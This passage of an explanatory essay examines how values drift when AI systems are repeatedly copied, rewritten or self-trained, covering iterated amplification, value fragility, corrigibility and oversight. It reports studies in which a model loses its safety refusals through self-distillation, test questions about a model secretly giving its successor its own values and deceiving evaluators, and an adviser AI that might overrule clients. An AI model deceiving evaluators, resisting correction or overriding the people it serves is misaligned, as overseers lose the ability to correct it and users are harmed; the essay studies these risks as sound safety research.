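Most of the losses from the library report came within 20 steps. Hedges, such as the warning that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. Quotations also disappeared within a few steps. The name Riverside survived in every chain, and the amount of money usually did too. Some categories contained only one item, so these results don't establish a general ranking of how well names, sums and dates survive. They fit a simpler pattern, in which the model kept the subject of the story and dropped qualifications and attributions.

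Cautious texts about artificial sweeteners became more assertive and extreme ones became less so, until all ten versions scored about 4.4 for certainty. The privacy text lost its attributed viewpoints and gained general frameworks. Some viewpoints may have survived in other words, because Ghafouri and Ferrara counted a viewpoint as present only if at least two of its keywords remained.

How much of an argument survived also depended on whether it shared a text with other arguments. In a debate about allowing apartment buildings, the environmental argument kept 34% of its key points when it was passed on alone and 14% when it shared a text with three others. Across two debates, sharing a text reduced the share of key points kept by an average of 15 percentage points for arguments that people find less persuasive and 3 points for more persuasive ones. With only eight arguments, the difference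 between those two losses was not statistically significant. Within the shared texts, however, the more persuasive arguments clearly survived better.

Ghafouri and Ferrara then gave people either the originals or the rewritten versions, with about 200 readers for each kind of text. Readers of the original library report answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the rewritten one. Almost nobody in the second group could say how many jobs the project would create or which councillor had opposed it. These readers noticed that information was missing. But for the sweetener texts, readers found the rewritten versions more credible, whether the original had been cautious or assertive. So a reader's confidence in a text is a poor test of whether its qualifications survived.

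### Short cycles and endless paraphrase

These chains had largely settled by the end, but a chain can settle in one respect and keep changing in another. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models repeatedly rephrase the opening sentences of books, film scripts and news articles. With greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token, most chains soon entered a short cycle. Qwen alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama changed the subject from "we" to "the story" in its first step, then alternated between "the story" and "the narrative" without returning to "we".

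Sampling, which sometimes selects less probable tokens, produced far more variety. Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini this way for 500 steps. The average chain contained between 104 and 163 distinct sentences, depending on the source, and at least two-thirds of the chains were still producing new ones in the last 50 steps. However, any difference in wording counted as a new sentence, so continued novelty doesn't show that the meaning was still changing or that the original could return. For example, a chain that has lost a hedge can keep producing new wordings of the sentence without it.

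### When the instruction produces the result

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) challenges research that uses language models to simulate human societies. It audited 576 studies, and six language models judged, on average, that half of the instructions in them steered the simulated participants toward a result. These models agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so that proportion is uncertain, but reruns of particular experiments support the general objection. In a simulation of fake news, the prompt had told the models to show confirmation bias. Removing that instruction reduced the proportion of simulated participants who believed the news from 56% to 33%.

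The paper also reran a telephone game in which language models played all 15 participants, but removed the original prompt's instruction to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". The meaning drifted faster. In this case the instruction had kept the message accurate, so the original experiment had understated drift.

*The PIMMUR Principles* also reports no significant difference between giving no accuracy instruction and asking for inaccuracy, but that comparison is less convincing. The estimate was four times as large as the estimated difference between the original prompt and no instruction, and much less precise, so the rerun can't show that the two conditions were alike.

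Part of the paper's criticism concerns whether simulated participants resemble people, which matters less when the question is how models treat one another's text. The effect of instructions still matters, and it appears in Perez and colleagues' results, where attraction weakened when the models had to preserve the meaning. Ghafouri and Ferrara told every model to "share the important parts" of what it received, so some of the shortening and loss of detail must come from being told to select. Without a second instruction for comparison, nobody can say how much. The instruction doesn't so easily explain why cautious texts became more assertive while assertive texts became more cautious.

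After 100 rewritings, 96% of their anxious posts still read mainly as anxious. The last step instructed Gemini to share the text with a human reader, and the figure fell to 27%. Most of the posts that changed became hopeful. Smaller changes in wording may matter less. When Geng and colleagues compared two versions of a request to rephrase, the wording made less difference than the choice between greedy decoding and sampling.

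### Losing a hedge from a text and from a model

In all these chains of ordinary prose, the models' weights stayed fixed and only the text changed. A model that drops "likely" from one report can still write "likely" in the next. Retraining the model on text without hedges, however, can make it write them less often. Geng and colleagues draw the same distinction between repeated rewriting and model collapse.

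One mathematical result applies to both processes. Suppose two chains start from different distributions of text, $X$ and $Y$, and then go through the same random step $P$. Geng and colleagues use the standard inequality

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(XP \,\|\, YP) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(X \,\|\, Y)$$

which means that the step can't make the two starting points easier to tell apart. $P$ could be a rewriting by a fixed model, or it could consist of training a fresh copy of a base model on the text and having it write new text. In either case, information about the original can only stay the same or decrease. The inequality doesn't say what will disappear or how fast, and it no longer applies to the whole process if H adds new information about the original in each round.

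The advantage of reusable patterns over isolated facts probably also holds for both processes. It appeared in people, in Guo and colleagues' retrained models, and partly in the word lists produced by Llama with fixed weights. All three also provide evidence that distinctions merge when no task requires them. There is little reason to expect retraining to reproduce a certainty score of 4.4 or a two-sentence cycle, because these depend on a particular model, prompt and decoding method. Even the direction of change can differ. The library report shrank to a quarter of its length, while responses grew longer in Ren and colleagues' repeated training.

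Rewriting and retraining may also remove things in a different order. "Likely" is a common word, so a retrained model would probably keep it in its vocabulary, but rewriting removed it from the library report almost at once. "Riverside" survived 100 rewritings because the whole report was about it. If the same report were one of 50,000 training passages, the next model might never mention Riverside.

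Iterated amplification combines both processes. H or H′ condenses subanswers into a final answer, much as a model in a rewriting chain condenses a text, and X then trains on the result. Suppose condensing removes half of the hedges, X learns to match the rate of hedging in its training answers, and H restores none of the lost hedges. X would then write half as many hedges as it originally did after one round, a quarter as many after two, and about 3% as many after five. If the final answers kept all the hedges in the subanswers, the same training would cause no decline. Developers could tell which case applies by counting the hedges in the subanswers and in the final answers before training.

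## Would the loss be harmless compression or a loss of values?

Repeated copying tends to remove hedges, rare forms and exceptions, but some of these make no difference to what anyone does. Whether a simplification is harmless depends on which decisions it changes. If H would decide $h(s)$ in situation $s$ and X decides $x(s)$, the size of any loss of values is

$$V = \sum_{s} p(s)\,c(s)\,[x(s) \neq h(s)]$$

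where $p(s)$ is how often the situation comes up, $c(s)$ is how strongly H would object to X's decision, and the bracket is 1 where the decisions differ and 0 where they agree. Harmless compression leaves $V$ at zero. An ordinary error rate leaves out $c(s)$, so a badly worded letter counts as much as a stolen inheritance.

### An adviser who forgets an exception

Suppose H advises people about their money and follows the rule "respect the client's wishes, except when they are being coerced". After several rounds of copying, X follows a shorter rule, "respect the client's wishes".

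| Request | H's rule | X's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A client wants to sell shares to buy a car | Sell them | Sell them |
| A client wants to give a large sum to a cat sanctuary | Make the gift | Make the gift |
| A client wants to leave everything to a nephew who has threatened her and is listening to the call | Delay, and find a way to speak to her alone | Change the will |
| A client wants to leave everything to a nephew who has pleaded with her for weeks | Depends on whether H counts this as coercion | Change the will |

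If one request in 2,000 comes from a coerced client, the two rules agree at least 99.95% of the time, apart from borderline cases like the last one. H could read hundreds of X's decisions without finding a fault.

The same shortening could also be harmless. If X takes a client's "wishes" to mean what she would choose if nobody were threatening her, the exception already follows from the main rule. Or X might work in a bank where staff interview every client alone and deal with coercion themselves, so coerced requests never reach X. The short rule then does no harm until the bank puts X on a telephone line without the interview, and that harm comes from the change in X's job rather than any further change in X.

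X could also state the full rule correctly but misapply it. Pope and his colleagues Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, who study how to supervise AI systems that improve other AI systems, warn of semantic drift, in which a model's words stop meaning what they used to. X might keep reciting the exception but apply "coerced" only to physical threats. It might instead apply the word to any client who rejects its advice, and then overrule people H would have obeyed.

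### How exact does a copy have to be?

In his exchange with Christiano about amplification, Yudkowsky pointed out that it's much easier to check that a system does a task than to check that it does nothing else. For example, a program might solve a Rubik's Cube and also use the computer's memory to send phone signals. The developers wouldn't learn about the signals by inspecting solved cubes, however many they checked. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would do nothing the person wouldn't do. Yudkowsky calls this the central interesting idea in the scheme, but he doubts that exact copies are feasible. Building a Go program that plays exactly like a particular master is harder than building one that beats him.

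How much protection remains depends on how the copy differs from the original. If it behaves just like Christiano with an IQ five points lower, Yudkowsky thinks it would very probably keep his goodness. If we know only that people can't tell the copy from the original, it could have any bad property that people can't detect. In the adviser example, a slightly less clever copy might misread a tax form but would still ask the nephew to leave the room. Another copy might lack the exception and still pass every interview.

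Yudkowsky also estimated how hard it would be to catch a rare departure by comparing predictions of a person's behaviour with what the person does. Suppose a dishonest predictor reserves a millionth of its probability for harmful messages and is otherwise perfect. Each real message then multiplies its odds relative to an honest predictor by $1 - 10^{-6}$. After $n$ messages, the odds against it are about $e^{n/1{,}000{,}000}$ to one, so reaching 1,000 to one takes about seven million samples. In the scheme he was discussing, each sample was a person thinking for a day. Christiano guessed that some cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor, but he hadn't worked one out.

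Iterated amplification makes copies of teams that themselves consist of copies. Yudkowsky lists what he would have to believe before taking a practical interest in it:

1. Developers can build AI systems able to learn imperfect copies of people, and imperfect copies of teams of those copies, before other AI systems cause a catastrophe.
2. Both kinds of copy reliably keep the goodness of the original people despite the errors.
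3. The copies are capable enough together to carry out a decisive task, their goodness governs what the whole team does, and copying the team preserves this.
4. Developers can trust the system that does the copying, or can get faithful copies out of systems they mostly don't trust, without needing millions of trustworthy people or a millionfold slowdown.

Drift threatens the second and third conditions most directly. On the fourth, Yudkowsky asks why developers would need amplification to align such a powerful system if they could already trust it to copy people faithfully.

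Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't plausible and says his plan never depended on it. He expects the copies to "mess up all over the place", and wants a process in which being much less clever doesn't make them harmful. He wants to keep harmful optimisation out of each step and have a smarter, assisted overseer examine each model, with some access to its internal workings. Developers would also search for the situations in which the model is most likely to behave badly. He says he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either this kind of oversight or reliable worst-case behaviour proved impossible.

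His reply deals better with a copy that works toward a harmful end than with one that has forgotten something. If X planned to cheat clients, an overseer might find traces of the plan in its reasoning. If X has only lost the exception, it has no such plan, and its reasoning about the nephew would look the same as its reasoning about the cat sanctuary. The search for bad situations could still find the fault if someone tries a case with a coerced client and H recognises that X's decision is wrong.

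### Can one missing part ruin the rest?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky gives a more general reason to worry about small losses. He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but doesn't dislike repetition, so it spends the rest of time replaying one excellent experience. Another mind enjoys feeling that it makes discoveries and helps friends, but doesn't care whether it really does. He thinks there is more than one value whose loss alone would remove almost all of the future's worth, though he doesn't claim this of every value.

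*Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes complexity from fragility. Human values are complex if no short set of rules can summarise them, and fragile if losing a small part of them leads to results most people would find unacceptable. Fragile values are like a phone number, since dialling nine of a friend's ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone 90% like the friend. Complexity alone wouldn't make compression dangerous. The grain in a photograph is also impossible to summarise, but a slightly blurred print that loses the grain still shows who is in the picture. Some of H's values may be fragile, while others may be able to lose detail without much harm.

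*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. How much the missing exception matters therefore depends on how strongly X optimises. An adviser who handles requests as they arrive meets a coerced client once in 2,000 requests. If X instead makes its own plans and tries to carry out as many client wishes as possible, its best plan might be to frighten clients into making simple requests, which the exception would have ruled out.

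Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, work out how small a disagreement can allow this. They give every possible state of the world a human value between 0 and 1. A training process guarantees that an agent's values differ from the human ones in at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states, and the agent then optimises. They call the agent's values catastrophic if, however it optimises, growing power always drives human value to its minimum. If people regard no state as perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic agent can pass the test exactly when

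$$\beta \geq \frac{1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of states. A single disagreement is enough.

Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only train 2 turns, 0.4 if only train 1 turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. An agent that agrees with people about the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1 will cause it. With ten such switches there are 1,024 states, so an agent that agrees with people about 99.9% of them could still misjudge one that is fatal.

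A different mistake about the same state would do far less damage. Suppose a simplified agent ignores collisions and subtracts only the penalties for the turns. It values the crash at 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2, which is still the lowest of the four values, so it makes the same choice as people whichever outcomes are available. This is harmless compression, even though the agent has the same 75% agreement with people as the catastrophic agent. It becomes a loss of values when the agent has to weigh risks. Given a choice between turning train 1 and a gamble with a 40% chance that both trains go straight and a 60% chance of a crash, people would turn the train (an expected value of 0.40 against 0.36), but the simplified agent would gamble (0.48 against 0.40).

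The result is less bleak when people consider many outcomes perfect. Because 1 is the top of the scale, an agent that ranks the worst state above a perfect one must also misjudge the perfect one. If 100 of the 1,024 states were perfect, a catastrophic agent would have to misjudge at least 101 states, or 9.9% of the total, as long as people assign at least three different values overall.

In a continuous world, Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values can pass any test of average agreement, however strict. The proof adds a very thin spike to human values at the worst possible state. In an informal account, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, Cross concedes that such values aren't particularly natural and that the theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce them. Copying toward a simple prior seems more likely to remove an exception than to add a spike, so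 the theorem is a stronger reason not to rely on average agreement than to expect catastrophe from drift.

Copying might also weaken a value without removing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered agents that ignore one attribute people care about, and Neth objected in 2026 that simplified values might still respond to every attribute. Cross and colleagues therefore also studied agents that value everything people value but weigh it differently. A restaurant agent trained to care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. The worst it can do is choose the least valuable efficient trade-off. A trade-off is efficient if getting more of one thing requires accepting less of another. The wrong weights are therefore tolerable if even the least valuable of these trade-offs is tolerable.

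Cross and colleagues conclude that developers should limit how hard an agent optimises, for example by having it choose at random among its better options, instead of relying on training before release. In his later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith criticises a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. His own approach to safety depends on controlling AI systems' options as well as their motivations. A bank does something similar if it requires a second signature before X can change a will, so that someone can still catch the missing exception.

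### A disposition to accept correction

Christiano's main answer to fragility is that H's values needn't survive every copy exactly. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he describes corrigible AI systems, which keep people informed and in control and help them find and correct mistakes. Most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so a distorted copy of H's values would pass on its distortions, but a corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's. Even if it knows the overseer's preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want a better approximation. Christiano compares the series of systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because a small step to the side leads back down.

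He applies this to amplification, where the assisted team's values may drift, but the team will keep trying to correct the drift unless it becomes large enough to damage corrigibility. An X that had lost the exception might still tell H that the client's nephew had answered every question for her, and ask whether to go ahead. H would then restore the exception.

The attractors in transmission chains come from copying, but this one doesn't. Copying doesn't itself make X more corrigible, so the repair has to come from X's own behaviour, which copying can also change.

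The earlier pull-back model can show why this matters if correction depends on X reporting the fault and helping to fix it properly. Copying still moves X 5% of the remaining way toward its prior each round. Suppose X does each task less well in proportion to its drift. If $y$ is the distance drifted after copying, the fraction of the drift corrected is $a(1-y)^2$. The numbers are again invented.

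| Correction when X is fully corrigible ($a$) | Where X settles if it starts close to H | How far X can drift and still recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% of the way to its prior | 87% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 68% |
| 0.2 | All the way | It never recovers |

With strong correction, the attractor is as broad as Christiano hopes. It disappears when correction falls below about 0.21, whereas a constant correction of 0.2 from H held X at 17%. Even without the attractor, an X that starts close to H would take more than 100 rounds to get halfway to its prior.

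Christiano expects corrigibility to be easier to learn than all of human values, since predicting that people don't want to be deceived takes much less knowledge than predicting everything they want. In *Prize for probable problems*, which offered $10,000 for the best arguments against his approach, he acknowledged that corrigibility might be incoherent, hard to learn, less robust than he hoped, or lost during amplification. One commenter argued that alignment depends heavily on decisions in extreme situations, which are hard to test even after the first round. Christiano replied that he was mainly concerned with whether the model stays corrigible in those situations. He suspected that training methods could prevent catastrophic failures there, but was even less confident of this than that corrigibility could be learned.

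*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* raises the possibility that the process is a random walk with no good attractor. People's values are partly contradictory and partly undefined, so H has to settle many questions along the way and may drop a value by not thinking of it at the time. If H also keeps whichever answers look best, the process may select models that are good at persuading H. A commenter replied that the criticism overlooked corrigibility, which might tolerate more errors than values do, but added that this tolerance might be illusory.

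*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* accepts that developers and a cooperative model can fix the faults they can see. It compares this to testing a cargo ship on a lake, where leaks are easy to find, but fixing them won't prepare the ship for an ocean storm after ten years of wear. A corrigible AI helps less than one might hope, because it also has to guess how it will behave after learning much more and changing itself. The essay concludes that the approach will almost certainly fail, but this rests on the author's own attempts to imagine hidden faults, which the essay admits could exaggerate the danger.

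Experiments could narrow this disagreement, but few people have tried. Max Harms, a researcher who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, told Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal.

### When a model stops refusing

There is more evidence about whether rules survive repeated self-training. Safety training gives a chat model a rule like H's rule for advisers: it should do what the user asks except when this would cause harm. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that a model can lose this exception even when it trains on its own refusals.

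The experiment used Qwen3 and Phi-4 models with 14 billion parameters. The same model acted as teacher and student, but the teacher's prompt contained an extra cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Training moved the student's token probabilities closer to the teacher's, even though the student's prompt lacked the cue. After each small update, the new model became the next teacher. The training set consisted of 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models had refused or answered safely.

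The researchers then tested the models on 440 other unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. In a variation, they trained only on harmless requests, chosen by a program that estimated which ones would do the most damage.

| Training with the cue "Excellent" | Unsafe requests Qwen3 complied with | Unsafe requests Phi-4 complied with |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 26% |
| Harmful requests, answers written by the teacher | 97% | 94% |
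| Selected harmless requests, answers written by the teacher | 83% | 70% |
| Selected harmless requests, answers written by the student | 53% | 70% |

The cue "I like Owls" had similar effects, while "Do not help with my request" lowered compliance or left it about the same. In a more realistic version, another model played a user who praised Qwen3's refusals, and compliance still rose to as much as 64%. The problem was worse in larger models. The models still did mathematics and followed ordinary instructions as well as before, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have mistaken the change for harmless compression.

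Adding the cues to a prompt didn't make the original models more compliant, so testing the first teacher would not have revealed what repeated training would do.

Several features of the experiment limit what it implies for iterated amplification. It had no overseer and no amplification, and the training set was tiny. Harmless requests picked at random did not cause the problem, but mixing them with the harmful ones did not prevent it. The researchers reported each model's results from the point in training where its combined score on two safety benchmarks was worst. After training on selected harmless requests, Qwen3 showed 83% compliance on SORRY-Bench but scored only 24% on the other benchmark, which rates how harmful an answer is. The two benchmarks use different questions, but the gap suggests that a model can stop refusing without giving very harmful answers.

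Nobody has followed such changes for long. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that alignment can shift over a limited sequence of updates and lists longer sequences as an open question.

### Measurements that would tell the two apart

Developers could test whether X has lost the exception for coercion by writing pairs of requests that differ only in whether someone is threatening the client. If X still has the exception, it will treat the two requests in each pair differently. If it handles 300 varied coerced requests correctly, its failure rate on requests like these is probably below 1%. Developers would have to sample about 600,000 ordinary requests to find 300 coerced ones by chance.

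Developers need to test conflicts between rules separately, because X could keep every rule but change which one takes priority. H might normally keep a client's secrets but break a confidence to protect her from the nephew. Ten rules can conflict in 45 pairs, too many to test in every variation, so developers would have to start with the conflicts that H considers most serious. They could then vary one feature of a case at a time, such as the pressure on the client. If H stops following her instructions when the pressure reaches level 4 on a ten-point scale, and X stops at level 7, then X has departed from H at levels 4 through 6.

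The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of cases. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes monitoring self-improving systems by measuring each version's drift from the initial model instead of from its predecessor, so that noise between versions can't mask a long-term change. In iterated amplification, the initial X answers at random, so the baseline has to be H's own early decisions.

These tests cover only distinctions that someone remembers to check. Pope's group proposes a broader comparison. Developers collect many texts from an earlier and a later model, sort them into clusters by content, and have another model label the clusters. If 90% of the texts in one cluster come from the earlier model, the later one has probably stopped doing something the earlier one did. A cluster about clients' relatives might reveal the missing exception before anyone thought to test for it.

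If X fails, developers would want to know whether the model still contains the distinction. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) makes a similar comparison for cultural knowledge across 26 models. Further training made models refuse more questions on sensitive subjects, but their average accuracy on the sensitive questions they answered rose from about 0.48 to 0.66. This suggests that training suppressed the knowledge without erasing it, although accuracy may also have risen because the models refused questions they would have got wrong.

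Developers could ask X directly whether the client is acting freely, or retrain X on a few coerced cases and see whether it learns faster than a model that never had the exception. Quick recovery would make the repair easier, but X's ability to recognise coercion doesn't help the client with the threatening nephew if X ignores it.

It would also be useful to know whether X helps with the repair. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a question about a model designing its successor. The model can follow the official specification, or it can secretly give the successor its own values and deceive the evaluators. The answer is weak evidence, because a model willing to deceive evaluators has an obvious reason to say it would follow the specification. In tests described in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), a model sets its successor's configuration, and can make it a continuation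 of itself or hand it over to the operator.

Developers could test Christiano's idea more directly by removing the exception on purpose. They would train one version of X to ignore coercion, tell neither H nor X about it, and run several more rounds of amplification and distillation. In a second set of runs, H would get the same help, but the developers would delete any warnings or questions that X raised about its own decisions. If the exception returned in the first set but not in the second, X's willingness to accept correction would have repaired the damage. If it returned in both, H would have restored it without X's warnings or questions.
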